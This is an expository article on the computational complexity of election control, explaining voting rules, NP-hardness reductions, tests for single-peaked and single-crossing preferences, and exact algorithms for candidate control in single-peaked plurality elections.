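# Solving NP-hard election control problems with approximation algorithms and restricted preferences

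## What a chair can do to an election, and what an NP-hardness result says about it

Election control means trying to change who wins an election by changing who votes or who runs, without altering anyone's ballot. Researchers call whoever has this power the chair. The chair may be an election official, the head of a committee, a party with enough money to drive people to the polls, or a program that collects votes from other programs. The subject belongs to computational social choice, a field between computer science and economics that studies voting and other collective decisions as computational problems.

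Many results on control prove that, for a given voting rule and kind of change to the election, it is NP-hard to determine whether the chair can succeed. Roughly, this means that no fast method will settle every case. Since the early 1990s, researchers have often treated such a proof as a "complexity shield", reasoning that the chair may well have the power to swing the election but cannot work out how to use it. How much protection this gives depends on exactly what the theorem covers, and understanding that requires the definitions.

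### Elections and voting rules

An election consists of a set of candidates and a list of votes. Depending on the rule, a vote is either a ranking of all the candidates from best to worst, without ties, or an approval ballot, on which the voter marks each candidate yes or no. A voting rule takes the candidates and the votes and returns the set of winners. Several candidates may tie for first place, and under some rules there may be no winner.

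Several common rules award points by position in the ranking. Under plurality, each voter's top candidate gets one point. Under t-approval, each of the top t candidates gets one point, and under t-veto, every candidate except the bottom t gets one. With m candidates, t-veto is the same rule as (m − t)-approval, so the distinction matters only when t stays fixed while the number of candidates grows. The Borda rule gives m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last. Approval voting uses approval ballots, on which a voter may approve any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most approvals wins.

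In Condorcet voting, a candidate wins only by beating every other candidate head-to-head. One candidate beats another if more than half of the voters rank the first above the second. There is at most one winner, and there may be none. For example, no one wins if three voters rank a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, because a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one.

*Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types* (Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues, 2023) uses a small election with four voters as an illustration. Two rank a > b > c, one ranks a > c > b, and one ranks b > c > a. Candidate a wins under plurality by three votes to one, wins under Borda with 6 points to b's 4 and c's 2, and is the Condorcet winner. Under 2-approval, a and b tie on three points each. If somebody persuades a to withdraw, which is a form of control, a's three supporters vote for their next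 choices, and b beats c under plurality by three votes to one.

### What the chair may change

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick set out the main kinds of control in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (1992). They studied constructive control, in which the chair wants a preferred candidate, p, to win. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005; journal version 2007) added destructive control, in which the chair only wants to stop a particular candidate from winning.

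Control by adding voters starts from a list of registered voters, a pool of unregistered ones and a number k. The problem is to decide whether the chair can make p win by adding at most k voters from the pool. *The Shield that Never Was* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a party that sends vans to retirement homes to fetch members who have no car. In control by deleting voters, the chair may instead remove up to k voters. Its example here is a rumour that the police will arrest anyone with an outstanding warrant who turns up to vote. Hemaspaandra and colleagues give a milder example, in which a lecturer hands out course evaluations on a day when the dissatisfied students are away.

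The chair can also change the list of candidates, either by adding a spoiler who splits a rival's support or by deleting a candidate, for example by urging an independent to stand down. The chair may not delete p or, in the destructive case, the candidate the chair wants to stop, since otherwise the problem would be trivial. The 1992 paper put no limit on how many candidates the chair could add. Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* that this was inconsistent with the 1992 paper's other definitions, and later work restated the problem with a limit k.

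Partition is the least familiar kind of control. The chair can partition the voters by splitting them into two groups. Each group holds a first round over all the candidates, and the winners meet in a final in which everybody votes. Maushagen and Rothe write in *Complexity of Control by Partition of Voters and of Voter Groups* that Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick meant this as a model of gerrymandering. The model is crude, with two districts, no map and a run-off at the end. The chair can instead partition the candidates, as a committee head does when deciding which proposals the meeting will compare first. In one version, only one group of candidates goes through a first round, and its winners face the remaining candidates, who skip that round. In the run-off version, both groups hold a first round.

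First-round ties need their own rule. Under "ties eliminate", a candidate advances only by winning a first-round election outright, and under "ties promote", everyone who ties for first place advances. The choice can change the outcome. In an example from Hemaspaandra and colleagues, two voters rank a > b > c, two rank b > a > c, and one ranks c > a > b, so c comes last under plurality. The chair puts c's only supporter in one group and the other four voters in another. Candidate c wins the first group, while a and b tie in the second. If ties eliminate, c is the only finalist and wins the election. If ties promote, all three candidates advance and c loses as before.

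Whether control succeeds also depends on how ties for first place are treated. In the unique-winner model, constructive control succeeds only if p wins alone, and destructive control succeeds if its target does not win alone. In the nonunique-winner model, constructive control succeeds even if p ties for first place, and destructive control succeeds only if its target neither wins nor ties for first. The unique-winner model applies below unless otherwise stated.

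All of this also assumes that the chair knows every vote. Hemaspaandra and colleagues defend the assumption with the example of a university department where, after endless discussions, most people know where everyone stands. The assumption also doesn't weaken hardness results. Full knowledge is a special case of any model in which the chair's knowledge can vary, so a problem that is hard with full knowledge is also hard in the more general model.

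### Polynomial time, reductions and NP-hardness

Each kind of control gives a yes-or-no question: can the chair succeed, given the candidates, the votes, p and k? The obvious method is to try every option. If the chair can add 20 voters from a pool of 100 unregistered ones, there are more than 5 × 10^20 possible groups of 20, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 17,000 years to check them all.

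Computer scientists call a method fast, or polynomial-time, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Doubling the input multiplies the steps of an n³ method by eight. Trying all subsets of a pool of voters is not polynomial-time, because each additional voter doubles the number of subsets. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a polynomial-time method.

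NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, whether or not it is quick to find. Control under the rules above is in NP because, given a list of 20 voters to add, we can check whether p wins by counting the votes. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give us one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, in which case no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method. This is why nearly every theorem in this area includes the condition "unless P = NP".

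One usually proves a problem NP-hard with a reduction. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same yes-or-no answer. A fast algorithm for B would then also give a fast way to solve A, so if A is NP-hard, B is too. To show that control is hard, one therefore reduces a known NP-hard problem to a control problem, not the other way around.

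### Hardness as a measure of resistance

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick first applied this theory to elections by studying manipulation, in which voters misreport their preferences. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989), they presented a voting rule under which finding the winner is quick but finding a misreport that benefits the voter is NP-complete. Three years later, they asked whether the chair's task could be hard in the same way. Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2008) describe the resulting programme as a search for election systems in which the chair's task is computationally infeasible.

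A voting rule is immune to a type of control if that control can never make a candidate the unique winner who wasn't already (or, for destructive control, can never stop a unique winner from being one). If control is sometimes possible, the rule is vulnerable when a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether it is possible in a given election, and resistant when deciding this is NP-hard. The 1992 paper classified plurality and Condorcet voting for constructive control. *Anyone but Him* added destructive control and approval voting, and separated the two ways of handling first-round ties. The table combines the results from both papers for unrestricted preferences, with "hard" for resistant and "easy" for vulnerable.

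| Control by | Plurality, constructive | Plurality, destructive | Condorcet, constructive | Condorcet, destructive | Approval, constructive | Approval, destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding candidates | hard | hard | immune | easy | immune | easy |
| Deleting candidates | hard | hard | easy | immune | easy | immune |
| Partition of candidates (both versions) | hard | hard | easy | immune | easy if ties eliminate, immune if ties promote | immune |
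| Adding voters | easy | easy | hard | easy | hard | easy |
| Deleting voters | easy | easy | hard | easy | hard | easy |
| Partition of voters | easy if ties eliminate, hard if ties promote | easy if ties eliminate, hard if ties promote | hard | easy | hard | easy |

Most of the pattern is easy to explain. Under plurality, a chair who may add voters should add as many who rank p first as the limit allows. Deleting candidates is more complicated because each of a deleted candidate's votes passes to the next name on the ballot, which may be another rival of p. The best deletions therefore depend on one another. Votes do not transfer this way under approval and Condorcet voting. Adding a candidate changes neither the existing candidates' approval totals nor the head-to-head results between them, so it cannot turn an existing candidate into the sole winner.

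Voters are the difficult part under approval and Condorcet voting, because a voter who helps p against one rival may help another rival against p. A destructive chair avoids this difficulty, since only one rival needs to catch up with the target. Under approval, the chair can count, for each rival, how many voters who approve that rival but not the target are needed to produce a tie, and then choose the rival who needs the fewest.

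Hemaspaandra and colleagues give a loose intuition for the split entries under plurality. If ties eliminate, at most one candidate comes out of each group of voters, so a program can try every possibility. If ties promote, any of exponentially many subsets of the candidates may reach the final.

According to the survey *Control in Computational Social Choice* (2025), Borda is resistant to constructive control by adding or deleting either candidates or voters, and vulnerable to all the destructive counterparts. A small change in the problem can also change its complexity. Under 3-approval, control by adding voters is easy, but control by deleting them is NP-complete. Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* as a warning against treating the two problems as symmetric.

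For some years researchers more or less competed to find rules with many "hard" entries. There are 44 standard control types, counting both goals, both winner models and all the partition variants. Carleton and colleagues report that seven pairs of these types are the same problem under every voting rule, so some tallies of "hard" entries counted the same resistance twice. The algorithms behind "easy" entries can also contain errors. In March 2026 Hemaspaandra and colleagues published a correction to their algorithm for destructive partition of voters under approval with ties promoted, which had wrongly returned "impossible" for one seven-vote election. The corrected algorithm still runs in polynomial time, so the entry remains "easy".

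### One reduction in full: from Set Cover to adding voters

The hardness result for adding voters under approval has a short proof that shows what sort of election the theorem is about. The proof starts from Set Cover, a classic NP-complete problem. Given a set of elements, a family of subsets that together contain every element, and a number k, the problem is to decide whether at most k of the subsets are enough to contain every element.

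Bui and colleagues translate it into an election in which every element is a rival of p and there are no registered voters. For each subset S in the family, the pool contains one unregistered voter, who approves p and every rival outside S. The limit on added voters is the same k.

Take three elements, 1, 2 and 3, and the subsets {1}, {2}, {3} and {1,2}. The pool then holds four voters:

| Voter for | p | Rival 1 | Rival 2 | Rival 3 |
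|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | yes | no | yes | yes |
| {2} | yes | yes | no | yes |
| {3} | yes | yes | yes | no |
| {1,2} | yes | no | no | yes |

If the chair adds the voters for {3} and {1,2}, p has two approvals and each rival has one, so p wins alone. Adding only one voter is not enough, because each of the four approves at least one rival, who then ties with p at one approval. Adding the voters for {1} and {2} also fails, because both approve rival 3, who then ties with p at two approvals. Correspondingly, the subsets {3} and {1,2} cover every element, no single subset does, and {1} and {2} leave out 3.

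The general argument uses the same count. If the chair adds j voters, p has j approvals, because all of them approve p. A rival x has j approvals minus one for each added voter whose subset contains x. So p is strictly ahead of x exactly when at least one of the chosen subsets contains x, and p wins alone exactly when the chosen subsets contain every element. A group of at most k voters therefore makes p win exactly when their subsets form a cover. The election has one ballot per subset, so it can be written down in polynomial time, which completes the reduction. A chair with a fast and always correct method for this control problem could use it to solve Set Cover.

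The proof also works in the nonunique-winner model, which allows ties, but the election above needs one change because p already ties with every rival at zero approvals. The change is to include one registered voter who approves every rival but not p. Each rival then starts one approval ahead, and p draws level with x exactly when some chosen subset contains x.

The problem is NP-hard even when every unregistered voter approves just four candidates. This follows from a construction by Hemaspaandra and colleagues, who started from a related problem, Exact Cover by Three-Sets. That problem has 3k elements and subsets of size three, and the question is whether some of the subsets contain every element exactly once. In their election, the elements are p's rivals, and k − 2 registered voters approve every rival and not p. Each subset has an unregistered voter who approves p and the three rivals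 in that subset. If k subsets form an exact cover, adding their voters brings p to k approvals and every rival to k − 1. Conversely, p can win alone with at most k additions only if the chair adds exactly k voters and no rival gains more than one approval. Those voters give 3k approvals to the 3k rivals, so each rival gains exactly one and the subsets form an exact cover.

### What the theorem leaves open

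NP-hardness is a worst-case result: unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method is correct on every input. A method could still be fast on nearly all the inputs that arise in practice, because the reduction proves that hard elections exist but not how common they are. Some elections are easy. If the pool contains k voters who approve only p, the chair can do no better than to add them. If k is 2 and the pool has 1,000 voters, there are about half a million pairs, and a laptop can try them all.

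The theorem also concerns the exact question of whether k additions suffice, but a chair who could succeed by registering 40 voters may not mind registering 45. Bui and colleagues object to treating NP-hardness as protection for this reason. They argue that a suboptimal solution may be acceptable in practice, and that some NP-hard problems have fast algorithms whose solutions are always within a known factor of the smallest.

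Finally, the voters may vote in any way at all, and the proofs rely on this. Faliszewski and colleagues argue that the reductions "centrally need complex collections of votes to work", and that many of them fail when the votes are single-peaked. For approval ballots, this means that the candidates can be placed in order on a line so that each voter approves an unbroken block of them. The small election above isn't single-peaked. Three of its voters each approve three of the four candidates, leaving out 1, 2 and 3 respectively. An unbroken block of three must leave out a candidate at one end of the line, and 1, 2 and 3 can't all be at the two ends.

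## Testing whether the votes fit a single-peaked or single-crossing pattern

Many NP-hardness results for control no longer hold when the votes are single-peaked, so anyone who relies on such a result for protection needs to know whether the votes are. A computer can check this quickly, even in a very large election. Real rankings seldom fit exactly, and the known exceptions come mostly from voters who nearly agree.

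### Single-peaked votes

The economist Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948, with votes on quantities such as tax rates in mind. Each voter has an ideal rate and likes other rates less the further they lie above or below it. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) write in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* that we would be surprised by a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%, followed by 70% and then 40%.

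A set of rankings is single-peaked if the candidates can be placed in one left-to-right order, called an axis, so that every voter ranks candidates lower and lower moving away from their favourite in either direction. Voters may have different favourites, and may rank candidates on opposite sides of their favourite in any order relative to each other. On the axis a, b, c, d, the rankings b > c > d > a and b > a > c > d both fit. The ranking b > d > c > a does not, because c lies between b and d on the axis but is ranked below both. This dip is called a valley, and a ranking fits an axis exactly when it has no valley. Equivalently, the voter's top two candidates, top three and so on each form an unbroken block of the axis.

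If votes are single-peaked, only the two candidates at the ends of the axis can come last on anyone's ballot, so small cases can often be settled by eye. In the four-voter election used earlier to compare voting rules, two voters rank a > b > c, one ranks a > c > b and one ranks b > c > a. Each of the three candidates comes last on some ballot, so no axis makes these votes single-peaked.

As we saw, the small Set Cover election fails the test for approval ballots, which requires each voter's approved candidates to form an unbroken block of the axis. The elections in the hardness proof where every unregistered voter approves p and three rivals can pass only if the chair's problem is trivial. When k is at least 3, these elections have registered voters who approve everyone except p, so p must be at one end of the axis. Only one block of four candidates includes that end, so all the unregistered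 voters would have to cast the same ballot.

### Single-crossing votes

Unlike single-peakedness, which orders the candidates, single-crossing orders the voters. A set of rankings is single-crossing if we can line up the voters so that, for every pair of candidates, the preference between the two switches at most once along the line.

*Single-Crossing Implementation* (Cohen, Elkind and Lakhani, 2019) illustrates this with the positions of four British newspapers on Brexit in 2019. The options were to remain or delay (R), accept Theresa May's deal (D), or leave with no deal (N).

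| Newspaper | Ranking |
|---|---|
| The Guardian | R > D > N |
| The Times | D > R > N |
| The Sun | D > N > R |
| The Daily Telegraph | N > D > R |

Each pair switches order only once down the table, first R and D, then R and N, then D and N. These rankings are also single-peaked on the axis R, D, N. Cohen and colleagues call the single-crossing property "very fragile" because a wider sample of newspapers might include a left-leaning one that supports no deal.

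Neither property implies the other. The four-voter election above is not single-peaked, but it is single-crossing, because each pair of candidates switches order only once when the a > c > b voter comes first, followed by the two a > b > c voters and then the b > c > a voter. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) gives an election that is single-peaked but not single-crossing. Its four voters rank a > b > c > d, a > b > d > c, b > a > d > c and b > a > c > d, which fits the axis c, a, b, d. The first two voters would have to be neighbours in the line, and so would the last two, for a and b to switch only once. For c and d to switch only once, the second and third voters would have to be neighbours, and so would the first and fourth. No order can satisfy all of this, because a line of four voters has only three neighbouring pairs and these conditions require four.

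Both properties rule out majority cycles, which can leave Condorcet voting without a winner. If an odd number of single-peaked voters are ordered by the position of their favourites on the axis, the middle voter's favourite beats every other candidate. Against a rival to its left, it gets the votes of the middle voter and everyone to that voter's right, which is a majority. The same argument applies to rivals on its right. With an odd number of single-crossing voters, the ranking of the middle voter in the single-crossing order agrees with the majority on every pair of candidates.

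### Finding an axis for rankings

With ten candidates there are 1,814,400 possible axes, not counting mirror images, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical. Bartholdi and Trick published the first polynomial-time method in 1986, and Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk published one in 2008 whose running time is proportional to the number of candidates times the number of voters. That is about as long as it takes to read the ballots. Elkind and colleagues describe a version of the fast method that builds the axis from the ends inwards, and work through this example:

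| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | e > d > b > c > a |
| 2 | e > d > c > b > a |
| 3 | d > e > c > a > b |

The algorithm first finds every candidate ranked last on at least one ballot. Here those are a and b, so they must be the two ends of the axis. If three candidates came last on different ballots, the algorithm would stop and report that no axis exists. If the same candidate came last on every ballot, it would put that candidate at one end and repeat the step with the remaining candidates until it had filled both ends.

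Once a and b are placed, the algorithm finds who comes last among c, d and e. All three voters put c last, so c goes next to a or b. Voter 1 ranks both b and e above c, and c above a. If c were next to b, it would lie between e and b, creating a valley in this voter's ranking. So c must go next to a. The other two voters rank c above both a and b, so either place would fit their rankings.

Only d and e remain. Every voter ranks both above b and c, so the algorithm may place d and e in either order and return a, c, d, e, b or a, c, e, d, b.

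Suppose a fourth voter ranks d > e > a > c > b. By the same reasoning, this voter requires c to be next to b. But voter 1 requires c to be next to a, so no axis fits all four voters. The algorithm also reports failure if two candidates must take the same place.

Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, cite a theorem by Ballester and Haeringer that rankings fail to be single-peaked only if they contain one of two small conflicts. The first involves three voters and three candidates, where each voter ranks a different one of the three below the other two. The second involves two voters and four candidates. Voters 1 and 4 above are an example, since both prefer e to c, but one ranks b > c > a and the other a > c > b. If a computer test finds that the votes are not single-peaked, anyone can therefore check the result on two or three ballots.

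Single-peaked votes may fit several axes. According to Elkind and colleagues, we can get all of them from any one by reversing blocks of candidates whom every voter ranks above all the others. In the three-voter example, everyone puts d and e in the top two, so we can reverse that pair, the whole axis, or both, which gives four axes in total. A single ranking of m candidates fits 2^(m−1) axes, while two opposite rankings fit only one axis and its mirror image.

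### Approval ballots and the consecutive-ones problem

Testing whether approval ballots are single-peaked is the consecutive-ones problem. The ballots form a table with one row for each voter and one column for each candidate, with 1 for approval and 0 otherwise. They are single-peaked exactly when the columns can be reordered so that the 1s in every row are next to each other. Fulkerson and Gross gave a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem in 1965, and Booth and Lueker gave a linear-time one in 1976.

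Booth and Lueker's method keeps track of all the column orders that are still possible and narrows them down row by row. Suppose the first voter approves a and b, and the second approves b and c. Then b must be directly between a and c, but d may go at either end. If a third voter approves b, c and d, then d must go next to c, and the only axis left is a, b, c, d or its mirror image. If a fourth voter approves only a and d, no axis fits all four votes. The method stores the possible orders compactly in a PQ-tree, where the branches at some nodes may go in any order and the branches at others may only be reversed.

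Bartholdi and Trick's test for rankings also uses this problem. It gives each voter several rows, the first marking the voter's top candidate, the next marking the top two, and so on. Any column order that makes the marks in each row consecutive is an axis for the rankings.

Faliszewski and colleagues warn that one cannot test whether approval ballots are single-peaked by turning them into rankings, with the approved candidates first, and running a test for rankings. For example, three voters who approve all of a, b and c fit every axis, but if we fill in their rankings as a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, no axis fits all three.

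The test for single-crossing rankings uses a matrix with one column per voter. For each pair of candidates x and y, one row marks the voters who prefer x and another marks those who prefer y. The marks in both rows can be consecutive only if the preference switches at most once along the line of voters. Elkind and colleagues also give a faster direct method, whose running time grows as nm log m for n voters and m candidates. There is at most one suitable order of the voters, apart from reversing the line and swapping voters with identical rankings. If the order is already known, for example because views are thought to depend on income, it is enough to check each pair of candidates along it.

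### When the axis is public and when it is not

Most results on control in single-peaked elections treat the axis as part of the input, a convention that goes back to a 2007 paper by Toby Walsh. Faliszewski and colleagues defend it by arguing that the candidates' positions on the main issue are usually common knowledge. The axis must fit every ballot, including those of unregistered voters, and include every candidate the chair might add. Checking whether a proposed axis fits the ballots is easy.

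If nobody knows the axis, the chair can first run one of the tests above, which adds only polynomial time. Faliszewski and colleagues note that many of their proofs work without a given axis. They caution that votes may fit several axes and that the choice can affect some problems. The clearest case is manipulation, because in their model manipulators can cast only ballots that fit the axis. In control by adding or deleting, the ballots do not change, and whether p can win does not depend on which axis the algorithm uses.

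If the votes are single-peaked at the start, they stay single-peaked after the chair deletes voters or candidates. Deletions can also make votes single-peaked that were not before. For example, the three votes a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b fit no common axis, but removing any one of them leaves two that do. The problem could be defined to require single-peaked votes only after the deletions, but Faliszewski and colleagues prefer to require them from the start.

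### How restrictive the patterns are

We can count the rankings that fit a given axis by filling in a ballot from the bottom. The last place must go to a candidate at one of the two ends of the axis. Once we remove that candidate, the next-to-last place must go to a candidate at one of the two new ends, and so on until one candidate is left for the top place. With m candidates, this gives m − 1 choices between two options, so 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings fit.

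With m candidates, a single-crossing set can contain even fewer different rankings, at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1. Each new ranking along the line must reverse the order of at least one of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of candidates, and no pair may switch back.

| Candidates | Possible rankings | Rankings that fit one axis | Most rankings in a single-crossing set | Chance that 10 random rankings fit some axis |
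|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5% |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 7 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 11 | between 2.2 × 10^−8 and 1.1 × 10^−7 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 46 | between 1.9 × 10^−36 and 5.7 × 10^−33 |

The chances in the last column come from Lackner and Lackner, who assume that each voter picks a ranking independently and uniformly at random. For five candidates, there are 60 axes, counting each axis and its mirror image as one. A random ranking fits a given axis with probability 16/120, so ten random rankings all fit it with probability (16/120)^10. Multiplying by 60 gives the upper limit of about one in ten million. The true figure is lower because the calculation counts an election once for each axis it fits.

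Approval ballots are much less restricted than full rankings. With ten candidates, 56 of the 1,024 possible ballots fit a given axis, and any ballot that approves nobody, everybody or exactly one candidate fits every axis. If most voters approve only one or two candidates, passing the test is weaker evidence of a shared left-to-right order than it would be with rankings.

Voters do not choose their rankings at random, so Lackner and Lackner also considered two models in which voters resemble each other. In the Pólya urn model, each ranking drawn becomes more likely to be drawn again. At a setting common in the literature, the second voter has about an even chance of copying the first, and an election with ten voters and five candidates is single-peaked at least 43% of the time. In the Mallows model, every voter's ranking is a noisy copy of one reference ranking, and a parameter φ between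 0 and 1 sets the noise, with 1 meaning completely random. An election of the same size has at least an 86% chance of being single-peaked at φ = 0.05, but this lower bound falls to 2% at φ = 0.3. Other researchers' estimates of φ for real data sets, cited by Lackner and Lackner, range from 0.7 to almost 1, where the model gives no reason to expect single-peaked votes.

Besides counting the rankings a pattern allows, one can measure how far a random ranking is, on average, from the nearest allowed one. *Outer Diversity of Structured Domains* (Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues, 2026) measures this distance in swaps of neighbouring candidates, and a smaller average distance means a more diverse set of allowed rankings. On the axis a, b, c, the only rankings that don't fit are a > c > b and c > a > b, and each is one swap away from one that does. *Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (Faliszewski,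 Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) examined all 256,895 essentially different sets of rankings of six candidates that rule out majority cycles and would lose this guarantee if any ranking were added. The number of rankings in a set was only weakly correlated with its diversity (0.345). Sets in the family that includes the single-peaked ones tended to be less diverse than other sets of the same size. A possible reason is that, in this family, single swaps can turn any allowed ranking into any other without leaving the set, so the set covers a smaller region of the possible rankings. Single-peakedness is therefore a fairly restrictive assumption even compared with others that prevent cycles.

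How restrictive single-crossing is depends on the set of rankings. Faliszewski, Skowron and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Similar Are Two Elections?* that the full sets of single-peaked rankings for any two axes of the same length are identical apart from the candidates' names. Single-crossing sets can differ in structure even when no ranking can be added to them. With four candidates, one such set allows three different favourites, while another allows only two.

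### Exact structure in real rankings

The broadest test on real data is by Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*. They drew 500 elections from each of twelve data sets, with 15 candidates and 30 voters per election. Of these 6,000 elections, 79 were single-peaked (1.3%) and 138 were single-crossing (2.3%).

| Data set | Elections | Single-peaked | Single-crossing |
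|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly rankings of Ultimate Fighting Championship fighters | 500 | 77 | 138 |
| Weekly rankings of American college football teams over a season | 500 | 1 | 0 |
| Daily Spotify charts over a month | 500 | 1 | 0 |
| The other nine data sets | 4,500 | 0 | 0 |

By the formula above, random rankings of this size have a chance below 1 in 10^200 of fitting an axis. But the successes are poor evidence that voters share a left-to-right view of the candidates. In the fighting data, each "voter" is one week's ranking, and these rankings hardly change from week to week. Boehmer and Schaar describe the elections that fit a pattern as typically "quite degenerate", with voters who largely agree and whose favourites lie close together on the axis. They also drew all 500 fighting elections from 31 larger ones, so the 77 successes are not independent.

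The twelve data sets include race results, music charts and rankings of cities by quality of life. None records people voting for candidates, so they provide little evidence about political elections or committees. The studies of people's own preferences that Boehmer and Schaar cite found even less structure. Regenwetter and colleagues found no evidence of it in five-candidate elections for president of the American Psychological Association. Mattei built elections with three or four candidates from Netflix film ratings, and 0.03% of them were single-peaked. Sui and colleagues studied two data sets from the 2002 Irish general election, each with nine candidates and more than 10,000 votes, and neither was close to single-peaked.

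Three voters who each rank a different one of three candidates last are enough to rule out every axis. Among thousands of voters, some such trio is almost certain to exist, even if nearly everyone else thinks in terms of left and right. The exact test therefore suits a small committee better than a public election. Votes that fail it can still be orderly enough to produce a Condorcet winner, as they did in 86% of Boehmer and Schaar's elections, although hardly any of those elections fitted an axis.

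## Computing candidate control exactly in single-peaked plurality elections

If the votes are single-peaked, controlling a plurality election by adding or deleting candidates is no longer hard for the chair. *The Shield that Never Was*, by Faliszewski and colleagues (conference version 2009, journal version 2011), gives polynomial-time algorithms that find a successful change whenever one exists.

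Other researchers were already trying to get around NP-hardness results with methods that usually work or come close to the best solution. Faliszewski and colleagues argued instead that, for electorates with single-peaked preferences, the standard model in political science, "the complexity shield never existed in the first place". They concluded that anyone choosing a voting rule for an electorate they suspect is single-peaked must not rely on hardness results proved for unrestricted votes.

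Their theorem on plurality covers six problems: constructive and destructive control by adding at most k candidates, by adding any number, and by deleting at most k. All six are NP-hard for unrestricted votes and take polynomial time for single-peaked ones, in both the unique-winner and the nonunique-winner model. The algorithms also name the candidates to add or delete, so the chair gets a plan and not just a yes or no. (The paper treats voter control under approval voting too, by a different method.)

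### Why only the nearest candidates matter

When votes are single-peaked, a deleted candidate's supporters can only move to the nearest candidate on the left or right, whereas with unrestricted votes they may spread among all the rivals. Faliszewski and colleagues build all their plurality algorithms on the following lemma.

Suppose the votes are single-peaked, and let x and y be the nearest running candidates to the left and right of c on the axis. Then c's plurality score is the number of voters who prefer c to both x and y. If c is at one end of the running candidates, its score is the number of voters who prefer c to its only neighbour.

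To prove this, take any voter. If the voter's first choice among the running candidates is c, the voter prefers c to both its neighbours, x and y. If the first choice is to the left of c, then x either is that candidate or lies between that candidate and c. Single-peaked rankings fall as we move away from the first choice, so the voter prefers x to c. Similarly, if the first choice is to the right of c, the voter prefers y to c. So the voters who prefer c to both neighbours are exactly those who rank c first among the running candidates.

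An electorate of 20 voters on the axis a, b, p, c, d shows the lemma at work:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | a > b > p > c > d |
| 3 | b > p > a > c > d |
| 5 | p > c > b > d > a |
| 2 | c > p > d > b > a |
| 6 | d > c > p > b > a |

Candidate d leads p by 6 votes to 5. A chair who wants p to win and can delete one candidate has four options:

| Deleted | a | b | p | c | d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
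| nobody | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 | d |
| a | – | 7 | 5 | 2 | 6 | b |
| b | 4 | – | 8 | 2 | 6 | p |
| c | 4 | 3 | 7 | – | 6 | p |
| d | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8 | – | c |

Deleting the leader, d, fails because d's six supporters all go to c, who then wins with 8 votes. Deleting b, who has only three supporters, works because they go to p. In every row, only the scores of the deleted candidate's neighbours change.

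With the same numbers, a spoiler can change the winner. Without c, p beats d by 7 to 6. A chair who wants to stop p can persuade c to run. Candidate c takes two votes from p and none from d, so d wins with 6 votes to p's 5.

### Deleting candidates

The chair can help p by deleting p's neighbours, which raises p's score, and by deleting strong rivals. The lemma lets the chair handle these two kinds of deletion one after the other.

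After any set of deletions, p's score depends only on the nearest surviving candidate on each side. The algorithm therefore tries every way of deleting the i nearest candidates on p's left and the j nearest on p's right, where i and j can be 0. For each choice of i and j, it recounts the votes, deletes every rival with at least as many points as p, and repeats until p leads alone. If the total number of deletions is at most k, it has found a solution. If no choice of i and j gives a solution, control is impossible.

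The second step requires no guessing, because deleting candidates never lowers the score of those who remain. Suppose some set of at most k deletions makes p the sole winner. In the block where the algorithm has guessed p's neighbours correctly, p already has its final score. Any rival who matches or beats p now will still do so after further deletions unless deleted, so the successful set must include that rival. The same is true of every rival the algorithm deletes later, so it only deletes members of the successful set and stops after at most k deletions.

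In the 20-voter election, p has two candidates on each side, which gives nine blocks. Deleting b alone or c alone solves the problem. If the algorithm starts by deleting neither neighbour, p has 5 points and d has 6, so it deletes d. This raises c to 8, so it deletes c as well. All eight votes then go to p, who wins with 13, but this plan uses two deletions.

If p stands in the middle of 41 candidates, there are 441 blocks to try, compared with about a trillion subsets of the other 40. For m candidates and n voters, even a crude version of the algorithm that recounts every ballot from scratch needs at most on the order of nm⁴ steps.

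### Adding candidates

Adding candidates is harder to plan, because the chair has no forced moves. If a rival has too many points, the chair can add a new candidate on either side of the rival to take votes away. But the new candidate may get too many points itself, and the chair may have to add another.

The algorithm again starts by trying every pair of candidates who could be p's nearest neighbours on the left and right, skipping pairs with a candidate already in the election between either of them and p. Each pair fixes p's score, and p wins alone only if every other candidate has at most T points, where T is one less than that score. Because p stands between them, the two sides of the axis are now separate problems. The task on each side is to bring every candidate down to at most T points by adding as few candidates as possible.

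Faliszewski and colleagues solve each side by dynamic programming, which builds the best solution to a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones. For the left side, a slightly simplified version of their method numbers the candidates from left to right, including those the chair could add, and gives p the last number. It places a dummy candidate, number 0, at the far left, whom every voter ranks last. Let s(h, i, j) be the number of voters who prefer i to both h and j. By the lemma, this is i's score when h and j are its nearest running neighbours.

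Now define f(i, j) as the smallest number of additions, counting from the left end up to and including j, such that

- i and j both run and nobody between them does, and
- every running candidate up to and including i has at most T points.

The definition leaves out j's own score because this depends on who runs next on the right, which the program has not yet decided. Let cost(j) be 1 if the chair would have to add j, and 0 if j is already standing. Then

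f(i, j) = cost(j) + the smallest f(h, i) over all h < i with s(h, i, j) ≤ T.

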